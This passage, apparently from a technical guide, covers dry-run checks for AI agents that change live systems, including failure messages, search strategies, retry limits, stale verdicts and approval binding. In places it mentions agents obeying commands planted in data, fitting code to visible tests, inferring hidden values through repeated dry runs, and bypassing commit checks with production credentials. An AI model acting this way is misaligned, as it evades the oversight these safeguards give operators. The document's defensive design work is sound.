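| Verdict | Fail. The real service has not changed. |
| Goal | Three replicas in eu-2. |
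| Conflicts | (1) E1 sets r to 3, R1 requires m to be at least 4, and R2 limits r × m to 10. (2) E2 moves the service to eu-2, and R4 requires eu-1. There are no other conflicts. |
| Observed values | m is 4 and r × m is 12. The region is eu-2. |
| Permitted alternatives | In eu-1: two replicas with 4 or 5 GB each, or one replica with 4 to 8 GB. None of these achieves the goal in full. |
| Rules you may ask to relax | R2 and R4, using request_exception. The goal requires both exceptions. R1 has no exceptions. |
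| If neither option works | Report that the task is infeasible under the current rules, and name the conflicts. Do not edit the rules or the checks. |

The agent should check that an alternative serves the user's purpose before choosing it. Two replicas with 5 gigabytes each would raise total memory from 8 gigabytes to 10, which would help if the user wanted more memory in total. But no permitted alternative would let the service survive the failure of two replicas, if that was the user's goal.

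Unless a solver has shown that no permitted state achieves the goal, the message should not give the agent permission to report the task as infeasible. If the third replica failed to start because of a missing library, for example, the task is probably feasible, and an agent as literal as GPT-6 Astra might take the permission as a reason to stop. After a failed test, the message should give the test's name, the error, the relevant lines of the log and any edits that the software has shown to be responsible. If the list of conflicts may be incomplete, the message should warn the agent to expect more after its first repair.

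The software should fill in the message template from the results of the dry run, because a language model writing the message may suggest a fix that nobody has checked. Alternatives from a solver also need their own dry run. The message can't include faults that the checks miss.

### When the message has to leave something out

A full explanation may contain information that the agent, or the people it works for, should not have. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents*, give the example of a buyer whose agent asks a supplier's agent for 100 units. The supplier can confirm that it can deliver at least 90 without revealing its exact stock, its costs or its other customers' orders. The researchers recommend giving agents permitted values and hints for repairs, but only as far as each company's disclosure policy allows.

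An agent with unlimited dry runs can work out the stock level even if the failure message leaves it out. Suppose the stock is between 1 and 1,000 units, and each dry run shows only whether an order of a given size would pass. The agent can find the exact figure in ten runs by halving the range each time. The supplier could limit the number of dry runs, or answer only for a few fixed quantities.

Hiding a rule can also make a core misleading. If the agent is not allowed to know about R2, a message that lists only E1 and R1 falsely implies that three replicas can never have 4 gigabytes each. The message should list E1, R1 and "one rule that you are not allowed to see", and name someone who can see it.

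Observed values in the failure message need the same care as the copy. If a check finds two customers with the same e-mail address, the message can include the two record numbers but not the address. Values can also contain text written by outsiders, such as a customer's comment that tells the reader to run a command. Agents sometimes obey such instructions, so the text should be shortened and clearly marked as data.

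Some details are better left out because they make it too easy for the agent to pass the check without solving the problem. Arya and colleagues gave the model the risk of every move but never the best move, so that it would write general rules instead of memorising single answers. In a dry run, a message that gives a test's exact input and expected output could lead an agent to write code that handles only that input. The software can instead describe the kind of failure and keep some test cases hidden for the final check. The agent may then need more attempts because it has less information.

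## Searching with many dry runs, and what they cost

An agent usually needs more than one dry run. If its proposal fails, it can repair the proposal and test it again, or test other proposals, each on its own copy of the state. The best approach depends mostly on how much the agent learns from a failure and how long each dry run takes.

| Strategy | What happens | Suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
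| Repair in sequence | the agent revises one proposal after each verdict | quick checks that explain failures | a bad first idea may persist |
| Try in parallel | each proposal runs on its own copy | independent alternatives, tight deadlines | no attempt learns from another |
| Search a tree | the software saves intermediate states and resumes from some of them | chained changes whose early steps take long to repeat | it is hard to tell which state to resume |
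| Relax a rule on trial | the software tests the same proposal under looser rules | goals that the current rules exclude | the rule's owner still has to agree |

Splitting a proposal into independent edits can save many dry runs. Suppose a proposal has three edits with four options each. Testing every combination takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 dry runs, while testing each edit's options separately takes 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. One more dry run should then test the chosen options together, in case they conflict.

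Expensive changes, such as those that need a live deployment for each dry run, call for fewer candidates under any strategy.

### Sequential and parallel attempts

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared parallel and sequential attempts on 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each agent had five attempts per task. The parallel attempts were independent, while in the sequential version the agent read a summary of its previous attempt before each new one. The table gives the average score for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

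| Method | Without test results | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five in parallel | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five in sequence | 69.3% | 87.1% |

Without test results, the model had to choose the best of its parallel solutions itself, and the sequential version submitted its last one. With test results, a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed. A dry run supplies test results, so the right-hand column is more relevant here. In that column, the sequential version did better with all three models. However, the tests that guided the agent also determined its score, so some of the sequential version's advantage may come from fitting its work to those tests.

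Older and smaller models seem to gain less from working in sequence. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and small models derived from DeepSeek-R1 were consistently better at writing code with parallel attempts than with sequential ones. In the Terminal-Bench experiment, the advantage of working in sequence was also smallest for GPT-5.4 mini, at 3.5 points compared with 5.6 and 6.2 for the larger models.

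Each parallel attempt needs enough tokens to finish. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that split the same total number of tokens. At the largest budgets, splitting raised success from 65.7% to 72.0% on TerminalBench and from 67.3% to 70.1% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten attempts did better than one only when the total reached 23 to 30 million tokens, probably because with fewer tokens each attempt was too short to finish. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that require no tools, splitting raised the score from 41.7% to 60.6%. The benefit tended to be smaller for newer models, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on TerminalBench when its budget was split.

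An agent can combine the two approaches by testing a few ideas in parallel and then repairing the most promising one step by step. According to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), the drawback is the extra work of coordinating the attempts.

### Searching a tree of saved states

Suppose a change has three steps: convert a large customer table to a new layout, update the program that reads it, and switch users to the new version. If the last step fails, the agent could return to a copy saved after the conversion, so it wouldn't have to repeat the conversion, which is the slowest step.

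A step may fail because of a mistake made earlier. *SetupX* (2026) describes a system for installing the software that a code repository needs. An early fix can seem to work but cause a conflict several steps later, so the agent keeps a stack of snapshots and can go back several steps at once.

However, returning to a saved state is often worse than starting again. In *Returning to Development States*, Graviet and Shah (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 five Terminal-Bench tasks, with five runs of each and a million tokens per run. In one setup, agents made three fresh attempts. In the other, an agent made one attempt, then up to two new agents continued from states saved during it. The setup with fresh attempts solved the task in 17 of 25 runs, compared with 6 of 25 for the one with restored states.

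Graviet and Shah attribute the difference to several problems:

- The first attempt used up tokens that the later agents needed.
- The software chose states by simple signs of activity, such as edited files, which did not always mean progress.
- A restored state could contain a plausible mistake, and the new agent often kept working around it.
- The new agent had the files but not the previous agent's understanding of them. One such agent used about 190,000 tokens, while a successful fresh attempt used about 90,000.

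Saved states were more useful in another task, where the agent's progress was in a database that Git did not track. With 200,000 tokens left, agents that started from a full snapshot succeeded in four of five runs. Those that started afresh, or from the saved code changes alone, failed every time. Graviet and Shah designed this task to depend on the database, and Graviet works for Daytona, whose sandboxes the experiments used. Still, the result makes sense for a table conversion, because saving only the program would lose the converted data.

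A model can also choose which saved state to resume. In *TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a model with 9 billion parameters wrote a short summary of each saved state, then used the summaries to decide where to continue and what to do there. After training, it solved 54.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, another set of software repairs. FoldAgent, which hands subtasks to temporary branches and keeps only their reports, solved 43.3%. But TreeFlex took 29.3 minutes per attempt, compared with 6.4 for FoldAgent.

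Going back to earlier states may explain little of that gain. Before training, FoldAgent scored 49.5% when prompted to work in small steps, and TreeFlex scored 51.1% in a similar amount of time. Training then raised TreeFlex's score, while the share of attempts that returned to an earlier state fell from 43.0% to 12.2%. Working in small steps and spending more time on each task may have mattered more.

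The amount of branching also matters. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, repaired failed runs by teams of agents on 66 research tasks. A single line of repairs raised the share of tasks solved from 12.1% to 22.7%. A tree with up to three branches per state raised it to 30.3%, using about 5% more tokens. Repeats of the tree search scored between 27.3% and 30.3%, which is three to five more tasks than the single line solved. With five branches per state, the score fell to 28.8%, because the search had fewer steps left to follow each branch. When every attempt ran to the end before being judged, the search used 3.6 times as many tokens and solved no more tasks than the single line.

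A language model judged the unfinished attempts in that experiment. A dry run uses real checks instead, but they may not make sense halfway through a chained change. For example, the old program can't read the customer table once it has its new layout, so the test suite fails even if the conversion is correct. Each step needs its own check, such as whether the converted table has the same number of customers as the original.

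More searching doesn't help much if the scores are poor. In *SPIRAL*, Zhang, Ganapavarapu and colleagues tested a standard tree search on everyday planning tasks. Going from 15 to 50 rounds changed accuracy from 87.6% to 86.3% for one model and from 79.8% to 80.2% for another. Their own system, which adds a language model that scores each step, reached 98.4% and 83.3%. It predicted the results of actions without executing them, so it might not do as well with real changes.

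Reusing earlier attempts can reduce the cost. In *SWE-Replay*, Ding and Zhang (2026) generated ten solutions per software issue. After the first, each attempt had an equal chance of starting afresh or resuming from a step in an earlier one. With Gemini 3 Pro, this reduced the average cost per issue from $2.88 to $2.38, and the success rate stayed about the same. The method chose the step using simple signals, such as how rarely earlier attempts had visited the same files. In a test on 50 issues with another model, having a language model choose the step instead raised the cost from $1.52 to $3.31 and reduced the number of issues solved by three.

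### Testing a relaxed rule

If the user insists on three replicas in eu-2, every repair fails under the current rules. The software can instead test the proposal with some of the rules relaxed. Of the six minimal correction sets in the running example, only {R1, R4} and {R2, R4} keep both edits, so there are two options to test:

- three replicas with 3 gigabytes each, for a total of 9
- three replicas with 4 gigabytes each, for a total of 12.

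These dry runs can show problems that the solver can't detect, such as the service running out of memory at 3 gigabytes. If that happens, there is no point in asking for an exception to R1. The solver can also calculate that R2's limit would have to rise from 10 to at least 12. The owner of R2 can judge a request for that increase more easily than a request to drop the rule.

If a change fails under the real rules, the dry run should still report "fail" and give the result under relaxed rules separately. Otherwise, an agent might treat the relaxed trial as permission to commit. The owners should decide in advance which rules the software may relax.

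If each of ten separate conflicts could be resolved by relaxing any one of three rules, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations to test. It is usually faster to ask the owners which rules are negotiable before the search starts than to test every combination.

### Agents' speculative database queries

Searching with many trials also changes the workload of the underlying systems. In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) use the term *agentic speculation* for the many exploratory requests that agents send while looking for a solution. In their example, an agent finding a new crew for a delayed flight might try many assignments, each with dozens of database updates, before showing the best ones to a person.

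Liu and colleagues first had two small models translate questions into database queries. Success rose by between 14% and 70% as the models made more requests, whether in parallel or in sequence. When GPT-4o-mini made 50 attempts at the same question, often less than 10% to 20% of the partial operations (such as scanning a table or joining two tables) were distinct. A database could compute each repeated operation once and reuse the result.

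In another experiment, OpenAI's o3 combined information from two separate databases. It sent an average of 12.7 queries per run, but only 1.3 of them attempted the whole task. The rest mostly explored the data or tried part of the solution. A hint about where to find the relevant information reduced the average to 10.4 queries. A dry-run system could similarly tell the agent about R2 before its first proposal, which might prevent it from proposing r = 3.

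These experiments only read data, so they did not test changes on disposable copies. But Liu and colleagues also report that at Neon, the company whose database BranchBench tested, agents created 20 times as many branches as people and rolled back 50 times as often. They propose databases that keep thousands of nearly identical branches, share work between them, and estimate the resources a query will need before running it. They present this as a research agenda and did not build such a database.

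### Using a conflict to skip proposals

A core can rule out proposals that nobody has tested. In the running example, r can be from 1 to 5 and m from 1 to 8, which gives 40 combinations. Only seven satisfy both R1 and R2:

- r = 1 with m from 4 to 8
- r = 2 with m = 4 or m = 5.

The constraints in the core {E1, R1, R2} conflict for every value of m when r = 3, so the core rules out all eight combinations with r = 3, while the failed state r = 3, m = 4 rules out only itself.

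The software can often widen the conflict further. It replaces "r = 3" with "r is at least 3" and runs the solver again. The constraints still conflict, and this wider conflict rules out 24 combinations. With "r is at least 2", the constraints no longer conflict, because r = 2 and m = 4 satisfy both rules. Two more conflicts rule out every remaining combination that fails.

| Conflict | Newly ruled out | Left |
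|---|---|---|
| r of 3 or more, with R1 and R2 | 24 | 16 |
| m of 3 or less, with R1 | 6 | 10 |
| r of 2 or more and m of 6 or more, with R2 | 3 | 7 |

A solver could list the seven combinations directly. Skipping the others is worthwhile when the next check is slow. If testing whether the service starts takes ten minutes, 40 dry runs take 6 hours and 40 minutes, and seven take 70 minutes.

Only some failures justify this kind of reasoning. A service that fails to start with three replicas may still start with four, and an undetermined verdict doesn't rule anything out.

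If the software rejects a proposal because of a known conflict after the model has written it, this avoids copying the state and running the check, but not the model call. Putting the conflict in the prompt can avoid all three.

### When a remembered conflict expires

A remembered conflict stays valid only as long as its constraints remain at least as strict as when it was found. The table shows how various changes affect the conflict between E1, R1 and R2.

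| Change | Does the conflict still hold? |
|---|---|
| R2's limit rises from 10 to 12 | no, since 3 × 4 is now allowed |
| R1's minimum falls from 4 to 3 | no, since 3 × 3 is 9 |
| R1's minimum rises from 4 to 5 | yes |
| Someone adds another rule | yes, because adding a rule never removes a conflict |
| An engineer changes the real service's m to 5 | yes, because the conflict covers every m |

A conflict that depends on an observed value expires sooner. If the software has recorded that E1 and R2 conflict while m is 4, it must discard that record when m changes. A conflict based on a test is even less durable, because a new version of the program, a library or the test itself could change the result.

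The software should therefore store each conflict with the versions of the rules and any observed values it depends on. When one of them changes, a single solver call can check whether the conflict remains. If there is any doubt, the software should discard the conflict, because keeping an outdated one can rule out a valid proposal without producing an error, while discarding one too early only leads to an unnecessary dry run.

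### The cost of a search

The total time for a sequential search is roughly:

number of dry runs × (copy + apply + check + model call) + core extraction + upkeep of the constraints

The table compares a half-second check with a ten-minute live deployment for 12 dry runs. We assume that each copy takes 14 milliseconds, similar to DeltaBox's speed, that each model call takes 10 seconds, and that applying the change takes almost no time.

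| Part | Half-second check | Live deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 12 copies | 0.17 s | 0.17 s |
| 12 checks | 6 s | 7,200 s |
| 12 model calls | 120 s | 120 s |
| Total | about 126 s | about 7,320 s, or 2 hours and 2 minutes |

With the half-second check, model calls take 95% of the time. A faster copy would save little time, but feedback that avoids one attempt would save more than 10 seconds. With live deployment, the model takes less than 2% of the time, so it makes sense to let it run longer if this avoids a single failed deployment.

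Running all 12 in parallel would cut the wait to about 10 seconds or 10 minutes. It would not reduce the amount of computing, and 12 simultaneous deployments might exceed the cloud account's quota.

In the earlier example with 238 rules, QuickXplain took up to 86 seconds to extract a core. That is as long as eight dry runs with the half-second check, but only about a seventh of the time for one live deployment. Core extraction can therefore be worthwhile if it saves a live deployment, but not if it saves only a few dry runs.

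Upkeep of the rules is easy to overlook because it takes people's time. Suppose an organisation has 100 rules, an engineer spends two hours a year maintaining each, and agents make 1,000 proposals a year. Upkeep then takes 12 minutes of the engineer's time per proposal, almost six times as long as the whole search with the half-second check. But the rules also protect against people's mistakes, so it would be unfair to count all of this time against the dry runs.

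Comparing search methods also requires knowing how often they succeed. *One Readout, Many Repairs* (2026) compares the share of failures a method repairs within a fixed number of trials with the average time it takes. That time includes any preparation before the first trial and replaying earlier steps, so a method with quick trials doesn't look efficient if it needs many more of them.

### How many retries to allow

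Suppose an agent makes R attempts and each succeeds with probability at least *e*, whatever happened in earlier attempts. Each attempt then fails with probability at most 1 − *e*, so all R fail with probability at most (1 − *e*)ᴿ. If *e* is 0.3, the probability that every attempt fails is at most 17% for five attempts and 3% for ten. Nine attempts are enough for at least a 95% chance that one succeeds.

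Thompson (2025), in *Managing the Stochastic*, derives this bound and extends it to chained changes. For K steps and a target probability δ of completing them all, each step must succeed with probability δ^(1/K), so the limit per step must be at least:

ln(1 − δ^(1/K)) / ln(1 − *e*)

With five steps, *e* = 0.3 and a target of 95%, this gives 13 attempts per step.

The bound assumes that *e* stays the same after a failure. Thompson expects error messages to raise it, and they often did in tests of 13 small models on three programming tasks. One model wrote a working cache in 48% of first attempts and in 98% of runs with up to three retries. But another, Phi4-Mini, solved 60% without retries and 58% with them. If each retry had been as likely to succeed as a first attempt, it would have reached about 97%. It may have kept repeating its mistakes, as the models in Verma's experiments did when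 they saw their own failed programs.

The average success rate can also mislead when some tasks are impossible. Suppose half the tasks are impossible and the agent solves the other half with probability 0.6 per attempt. Its first attempts succeed 30% of the time, so the bound with *e* = 0.3 gives 83% success after five attempts, but the actual rate is just under 50%. After five failures, there is a 99% chance that the task is impossible. An agent that keeps proposing r = 3 also faces an impossible task, because *e* is 0 while R1 and R2 hold. Parallel attempts do not help if every agent lacks the same fact.

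Measured results suggest a fairly low limit on the number of dry runs. The code-agent survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* reports that one to three rounds of repair usually bring the largest gains. McFadyen and colleagues let models resubmit answers up to 999 times and told them only whether each was correct. The models made 90% of their total improvement within three submissions on SWE-Bench Pro and within five on TerminalBench. Without that feedback, they needed 14 submissions on TerminalBench. Almost all the unsolved SWE-Bench Pro runs with feedback ended because the model had given essentially the same answer three times in a row.

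A reasonable starting limit is therefore three to five failed dry runs. The software should stop earlier if a solver proves the goal impossible or the agent keeps submitting the same proposal. It can allow more attempts if the agent has learned something, such as a rule it had not seen. Dry runs that fail because of a network fault should have a separate limit, since the agent's proposal may be correct. A low limit also gives the agent fewer chances to find a bad change that happens to pass the checks.

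### When another method is cheaper

A static check reads the proposal without applying it. It takes less work than a dry run when the text contains everything needed to check the rule, as with E2 and R4. It can fully replace the dry run only for simple changes, such as editing a descriptive label that no program reads.

Making a change directly and undoing it if it fails can be faster than testing it first when the dry run is slow, failure is unlikely and the change is easy to reverse. Let D be the time needed to copy the state and check the change, *p* the probability that the change fails, and U the time lost to the failure and its repair. If the dry run would catch every failure, acting directly takes less time on average when *p* × U is less than D.

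Suppose a change to a private test server fails 5% of the time, and each failure wastes 30 minutes. The expected loss is 1.5 minutes per change. If the dry run is a ten-minute live deployment, it is faster to make the change directly and undo it if necessary. But a dry run that takes half a second is the better choice even for this server.

The calculation doesn't work if no amount of saved time could justify risking the harm. A command that might delete the only copy of customers' records needs a dry run even if the dry run takes two hours and the command almost always works.

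## From a passed dry run to the real change

A pass is valid only for the state the software copied. Suppose the agent proposes raising m from 4 to 5, and the dry run passes because 2 × 5 is 10. If someone lowers R2's limit to 9 before the commit, the pass becomes a *stale verdict*, and committing the change would break R2. *Mind the Gap* (2025) treats this as a security weakness of AI agents, which read the state in one step and act in the next as if it had not changed.

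### How quickly a verdict goes stale

Suppose changes to anything the checks read arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per hour. The chance that none arrives within t hours is exp(−λt), so a verdict t hours old is stale with probability 1 − exp(−λt). With six changes an hour and a verdict five minutes old, λt is 6 × 5/60 = 0.5, and the probability is about 39%. At the same rate, it is under 0.1% after half a second but 95% after half an hour, and a proposal can easily wait that long for someone to approve it.

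A stale verdict may still be right. If only one in ten relevant changes would make the proposal fail, about 5% of five-minute-old passes are wrong. The formula also assumes that changes arrive independently, but they probably come in bursts when several agents work on the same service.

Repeating the dry run just before the commit works well only if the dry run is quick. Suppose relevant changes arrive at random, λ per hour on average, and each one forces a new run. A run that lasts T hours then finishes undisturbed with probability exp(−λT), so an average of exp(λT) runs are needed. At six changes an hour, that is about 2.7 runs if each takes ten minutes and about 20 if each takes half an hour.

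### Checking again at the commit

The software can guard against stale verdicts in five steps:

1. During the dry run, record everything the checks read, with its version number. For the change to m, this includes r, m, the region and the limits in R1 to R4.
2. At the commit, compare these versions with the current ones.
3. If any of them differ, apply the proposal to a copy of the current state and rerun the affected checks.
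4. Commit only if the checks pass and nothing relevant has changed since they ran.
5. Otherwise, reject the proposal, tell the agent what changed, and let it start again from the current state.

In step 4, the comparison and the write have to be a single operation, such as "set m to 5 if the version is still 17". In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when they are separate, using sixteen operations in a PostgreSQL database, such as deleting a file or granting a role. When they forced a change into the gap between the check and the write, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe, the same as with no check. When changes arrived at random, they rarely fell in this short gap, and at most 0.2% of the writes were unsafe.

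The software should also record the versions itself. When Zheng and colleagues relied on the version number that the model wrote in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. One small model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals. If a harmful change advanced the record to that number, the write went through. When the software recorded the versions, the same test produced no unsafe writes.

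An agent may never finish if its proposals keep going stale. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system that, after rejecting a proposal, sends the agent the current file and a list of what changed, then briefly reserves the file for that agent. This prevents two agents from repeatedly invalidating each other's work.

### Which changes should stop a commit

Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, use the example of an agent that proposes an £80 refund when its limit is £100. While the proposal awaits approval, the limit may fall to £90, which still allows the refund, or to £50, which makes it invalid. Both changes give the limit a new version number, so a system that rejects a proposal whenever the version number changes would discard valid proposals as well as invalid ones.

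Zheng and colleagues measured this trade-off by introducing harmless and harmful changes just before each write. They also tested five hazards that the declared rules did not cover.

| Commit only if | Harmless changes that blocked the write | Unsafe writes under the declared rules | Uncovered hazards let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| a database-wide counter has not moved | 100% | 0 | 2 of 5 |
| the record's version is the same | 80% | 0 | 2 of 5 |
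| the rules for this action still hold | 0% | 0 | 5 of 5 |

Checking the rules avoids needless rejections, but it misses anything nobody wrote a rule for. The two hazards that every method missed were changes in other tables, such as a new reference to a file the agent was about to delete. Neither the counter nor the record's version covered those tables.

For most proposals, a version change should trigger a new check rather than an automatic rejection. For an irreversible change, it is safer to reject the proposal whenever anything it read has changed, even if this wastes some work.

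Both methods need a complete record of what the verdict relied on. Lyu and colleagues' system made the right decision in all 210,000 test runs, but the runs repeated only 15 cases, and the researchers had written the correct rules for each. When they deleted the record of the one crucial dependency in a random 10% of trials, the system allowed an invalid action in almost exactly 10% of trials. In another test, the commit compared the version of the customer's order but not the refund policy's version. The policy changed after the check, and all 100 invalid refunds went through. When the commit also compared the policy's version, it rejected all 100.

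The information an agent gets with a rejection also affects whether it retries the unsafe change. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with small models, agents tried to commit the unsafe change again after 48.2% of rejections when the message included only notice of a new version and the agents reread a possibly outdated copy of the state. The rate was 26.6% when agents received the current state instead, and 1.6% when the message also included the failed condition and its current value.

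### Letting only current work take effect

Salas (2026), in *Authority at Commit Time*, applies the same idea to organisations with many agents. Agents can work from old snapshots, but only a central service can make their proposals take effect. The service accepts a proposal if everything the proposal depends on is still current and the current checks pass. An old snapshot is harmless if only unrelated things have changed since. Dependencies include the organisation's policies and the versions of the model, prompts, tools and checks, so a pass from a check that someone has since replaced may not count.

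When the service rejects stale work, the agent discards the attempt and anything built on it, loads the current state and restarts from an accepted checkpoint. If the service is unreachable, the agent has to wait.

Salas tested parts of this design separately. In a simulated process for approving new suppliers, a tax rule changed after the first round of checks. In all three runs, the system repeated only the tax check and kept the legal and security results. In another test, recorded proposals passed through several programs on one computer. After someone withdrew a component, the service rejected the eight affected proposals, and a replacement component completed each affected task once. Eight unaffected tasks kept their original component.

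When every action went through the service, 18 commands produced 18 outside effects. Salas then let agents use some credentials directly, which produced eight more effects that the service's records missed. Comparing those records with an independent log revealed all eight within 0.13 seconds, but only after they had happened, and in a test where the log was complete by design. Version comparison therefore protects little if the agent can use a production password to bypass the commit procedure.

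### When the agent's notes are out of date

Agents also store facts between tasks, and these can go stale too. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 real sessions with coding agents and found 40 possible cases in which an agent relied on an old fact despite evidence that it no longer applied. In the paper's main example, an agent remembers that a branch of a repository is unprotected and proposes to overwrite its history, which the current policy forbids. A dry run might not catch this, because a copy of the repository's files does not include the hosting service's protection settings.

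StateWise changes or removes one stored fact at a time and asks the agent to plan again. If the proposed action changes, it depended on that fact. StateWise then verifies the fact with a read-only command or, if the fact concerns the developer's intentions, asks the developer. It corrects any error in the stored record so that later tasks don't repeat it, and has the agent plan again. On 150 tasks with faulty records, the agent acted correctly in 93.3% of cases with StateWise and 38.7% without it. A dry run could use the same method to find which stored facts a proposal depends on.

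### Two changes that pass separately and fail together

Suppose the service has only one replica, with 4 gigabytes of memory. One agent proposes adding a second replica, and another proposes raising the memory to 8 gigabytes.

| State | r | m | r × m | R2: at most 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 4 | 4 | true |
| First change alone | 2 | 4 | 8 | true |
| Second change alone | 1 | 8 | 8 | true |
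| Both changes | 2 | 8 | 16 | false |

Both proposals pass their dry runs. If the two settings are in different files, a tool that merges text finds no conflict either. Database researchers call this *write skew*. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) gives an example from programming, in which one agent removes a definition because nothing refers to it, while another sees the definition and adds a reference to it.

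Giving each agent its own part of the state does not prevent write skew. In an example from *CoAgent* (2026), one agent repairs a service while another updates a separate test version that is supposed to match it. The second agent has read the old settings, so the two versions end up different.

R1, R3 and R4 each read only one setting, so they don't need another check after a merge if the two proposals change different settings. The dry runs have already tested each new value. R2 reads two settings, so the software has to check it on the merged state. The same applies to rules that compare records. *Complete CALM* (2026) describes two separate changes that each create an employee with ID 7. Each is valid alone, but together they break the rule that IDs must be unique.

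BranchFS avoids the problem by invalidating all other branches once one commits, which can waste good work. Kuklev (2026), in *A Building as a Repository*, describes a less strict system called KIR, with which several agents can edit the design of one building. KIR handles a proposal as follows:

- The proposal names the version of the design it started from and the parts it may change.
- If the design has changed since, KIR works out which parts each set of edits affects.
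- If the edits do not overlap, KIR applies the proposal to the latest version.
- If they overlap, or KIR cannot work out all the dependencies, it saves nothing and returns a list of conflicts.

KIR saves the result only if nobody has saved another version in the meantime. In small tests, it rejected an outdated commit and identified the version to start from. It also merged edits to separate walls and reported a conflict when two edits changed the same wall. But the merge does not run geometry checks, so edits that don't overlap could still break a rule about the whole building. The merged design therefore needs its own dry run.

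Programmers can automate this with a merge queue. According to GitHub's *Merging a pull request with a merge queue*, the queue tests each change on the latest version of the code together with the changes ahead of it, and removes the change if a required test fails. In the table above, the queue would accept the second replica, then test the memory increase with r at 2 and reject it. A queue also helps when tests are slow, because other changes have to wait their turn and can't keep invalidating the result. However, administrators may be able to bypass the queue.

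### Approving the exact change that was tested

A person's approval should cover only the exact proposal that passed the dry run. Otherwise, an agent could get approval for one change and commit a slightly different one. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues point out in *Guarded Commits* (2026) that a log entry such as "Alice approved" does not identify what she approved. In their design, the approval record contains a hash of the change, the evidence that the reviewer saw and the version of the rules. A separate program holds the password for the real action and compares the hash with the change it is about to make. Any later edit invalidates the approval.

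Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design by reconstructing approval records from 271,035 past decisions in programming, translation and writing. This shows that such records can be built, but not that they prevent mistakes in a working system. *HGC* (2026) also limits each permission to one use and rechecks the approval just before sending the request, so an agent can't reuse an old approval to repeat an action.

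Terraform's saved plan files provide some of this protection. A user can save a plan, have someone review it and then apply that file. HashiCorp's *Apply Terraform configuration* explains that Terraform then performs only the actions in the plan. Without a saved file, the apply command makes a new plan, which may differ from the one the reviewer saw. The file can contain passwords in readable form, so it needs to be kept as secure as a copy of the state.

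Terraform can also detect some stale plans. According to a HashiCorp forum thread, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, Terraform keeps a numbered record of the infrastructure it manages and stores the current number in each plan. It rejects a plan if the number has changed by the time someone applies it. But changes made with other tools do not update the record. In HashiCorp's tutorial, someone deletes a storage bucket outside Terraform after saving a plan. Terraform still accepts the plan, then fails when it tries to put a file in the missing bucket.

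An approved change can have unapproved effects. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), marking an invoice as paid activates a database trigger that also inserts a notification. The paper's system, EffectMatch, makes the change inside an open transaction, lists everything that changed and commits only if the list matches what the application approved. On twelve business tasks, it rejected the incorrect result in all 39 combinations of task and planted fault, and accepted all the correct runs. A dry run could supply the list for approval, because the trigger would also run on the copy and the reviewer would see the notification in advance.

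### When the real change fails midway

A commit with several steps may stop partway through. Suppose the agent replaces the two replicas of 4 gigabytes with one of 8. The total stays at 8, and the dry run passes. If the commit raises m first, the service temporarily uses 2 × 8 = 16 gigabytes, which breaks R2. If it lowers r first, the service temporarily has one replica of 4 gigabytes, which satisfies every rule. The dry run should therefore test the state after each step, in the order the commit will use.

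With a larger service, the software can apply the change to one replica first and continue only if that replica works. This *staged application* limits the damage if the real system behaves differently from the copy. However, the old and new versions run at the same time for a while, so both have to work with the same database.

If Terraform fails midway, it records the changes it has made and stops without undoing them. The user has to fix the cause and apply the configuration again. For users who want to undo the changes instead, HashiCorp's *Terraform Rollback and Infrastructure Recovery Best Practices* recommends reverting the configuration or recovering an earlier state.

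Undoing a change is also a change, and Salas points out that the current rules may forbid it. Suppose the commit stops at one replica with 4 gigabytes, and someone then lowers R2's limit to 7 gigabytes. Restoring the second replica would bring the total to 8 and break the new limit. A rollback or a compensating action therefore needs its own dry run if there is time for one.

If the connection fails before the reply arrives, it may be unclear whether a step succeeded. KIR marks such a step as "unconfirmed" and requires the agent to check the real state before trying again. Repeating "add one replica" may add two, although repeating "set r to 3" is harmless. Bindschaedler and colleagues, like Salas, give each action a unique identifier so that a repeated request doesn't take effect twice. This works only if the outside service recognises the identifier or the software can check what the service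 has already done.

### Returning to a checkpoint with AgentRewind

Changes are easier to undo in a workspace that only one agent uses. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the agent's conversation and files together at each step. When the agent decides it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The system restores both the conversation and the files, then adds the note.

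In one task, an agent had to repair a software library and catalogue some image files, six of which were deliberately damaged and had to stay unchanged. It ran the cataloguing program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to just before that command, kept its repairs to the library and completed the task. An agent that could only continue never recovered the exact files, and one that restarted each time lost its repairs as well.

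Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind with GPT-5.4 on MettleBench, their own set of 82 long engineering tasks. They also tested it with one part removed at a time.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| Without restoring the conversation | 65.9% |
| Without the note | 51.2% |

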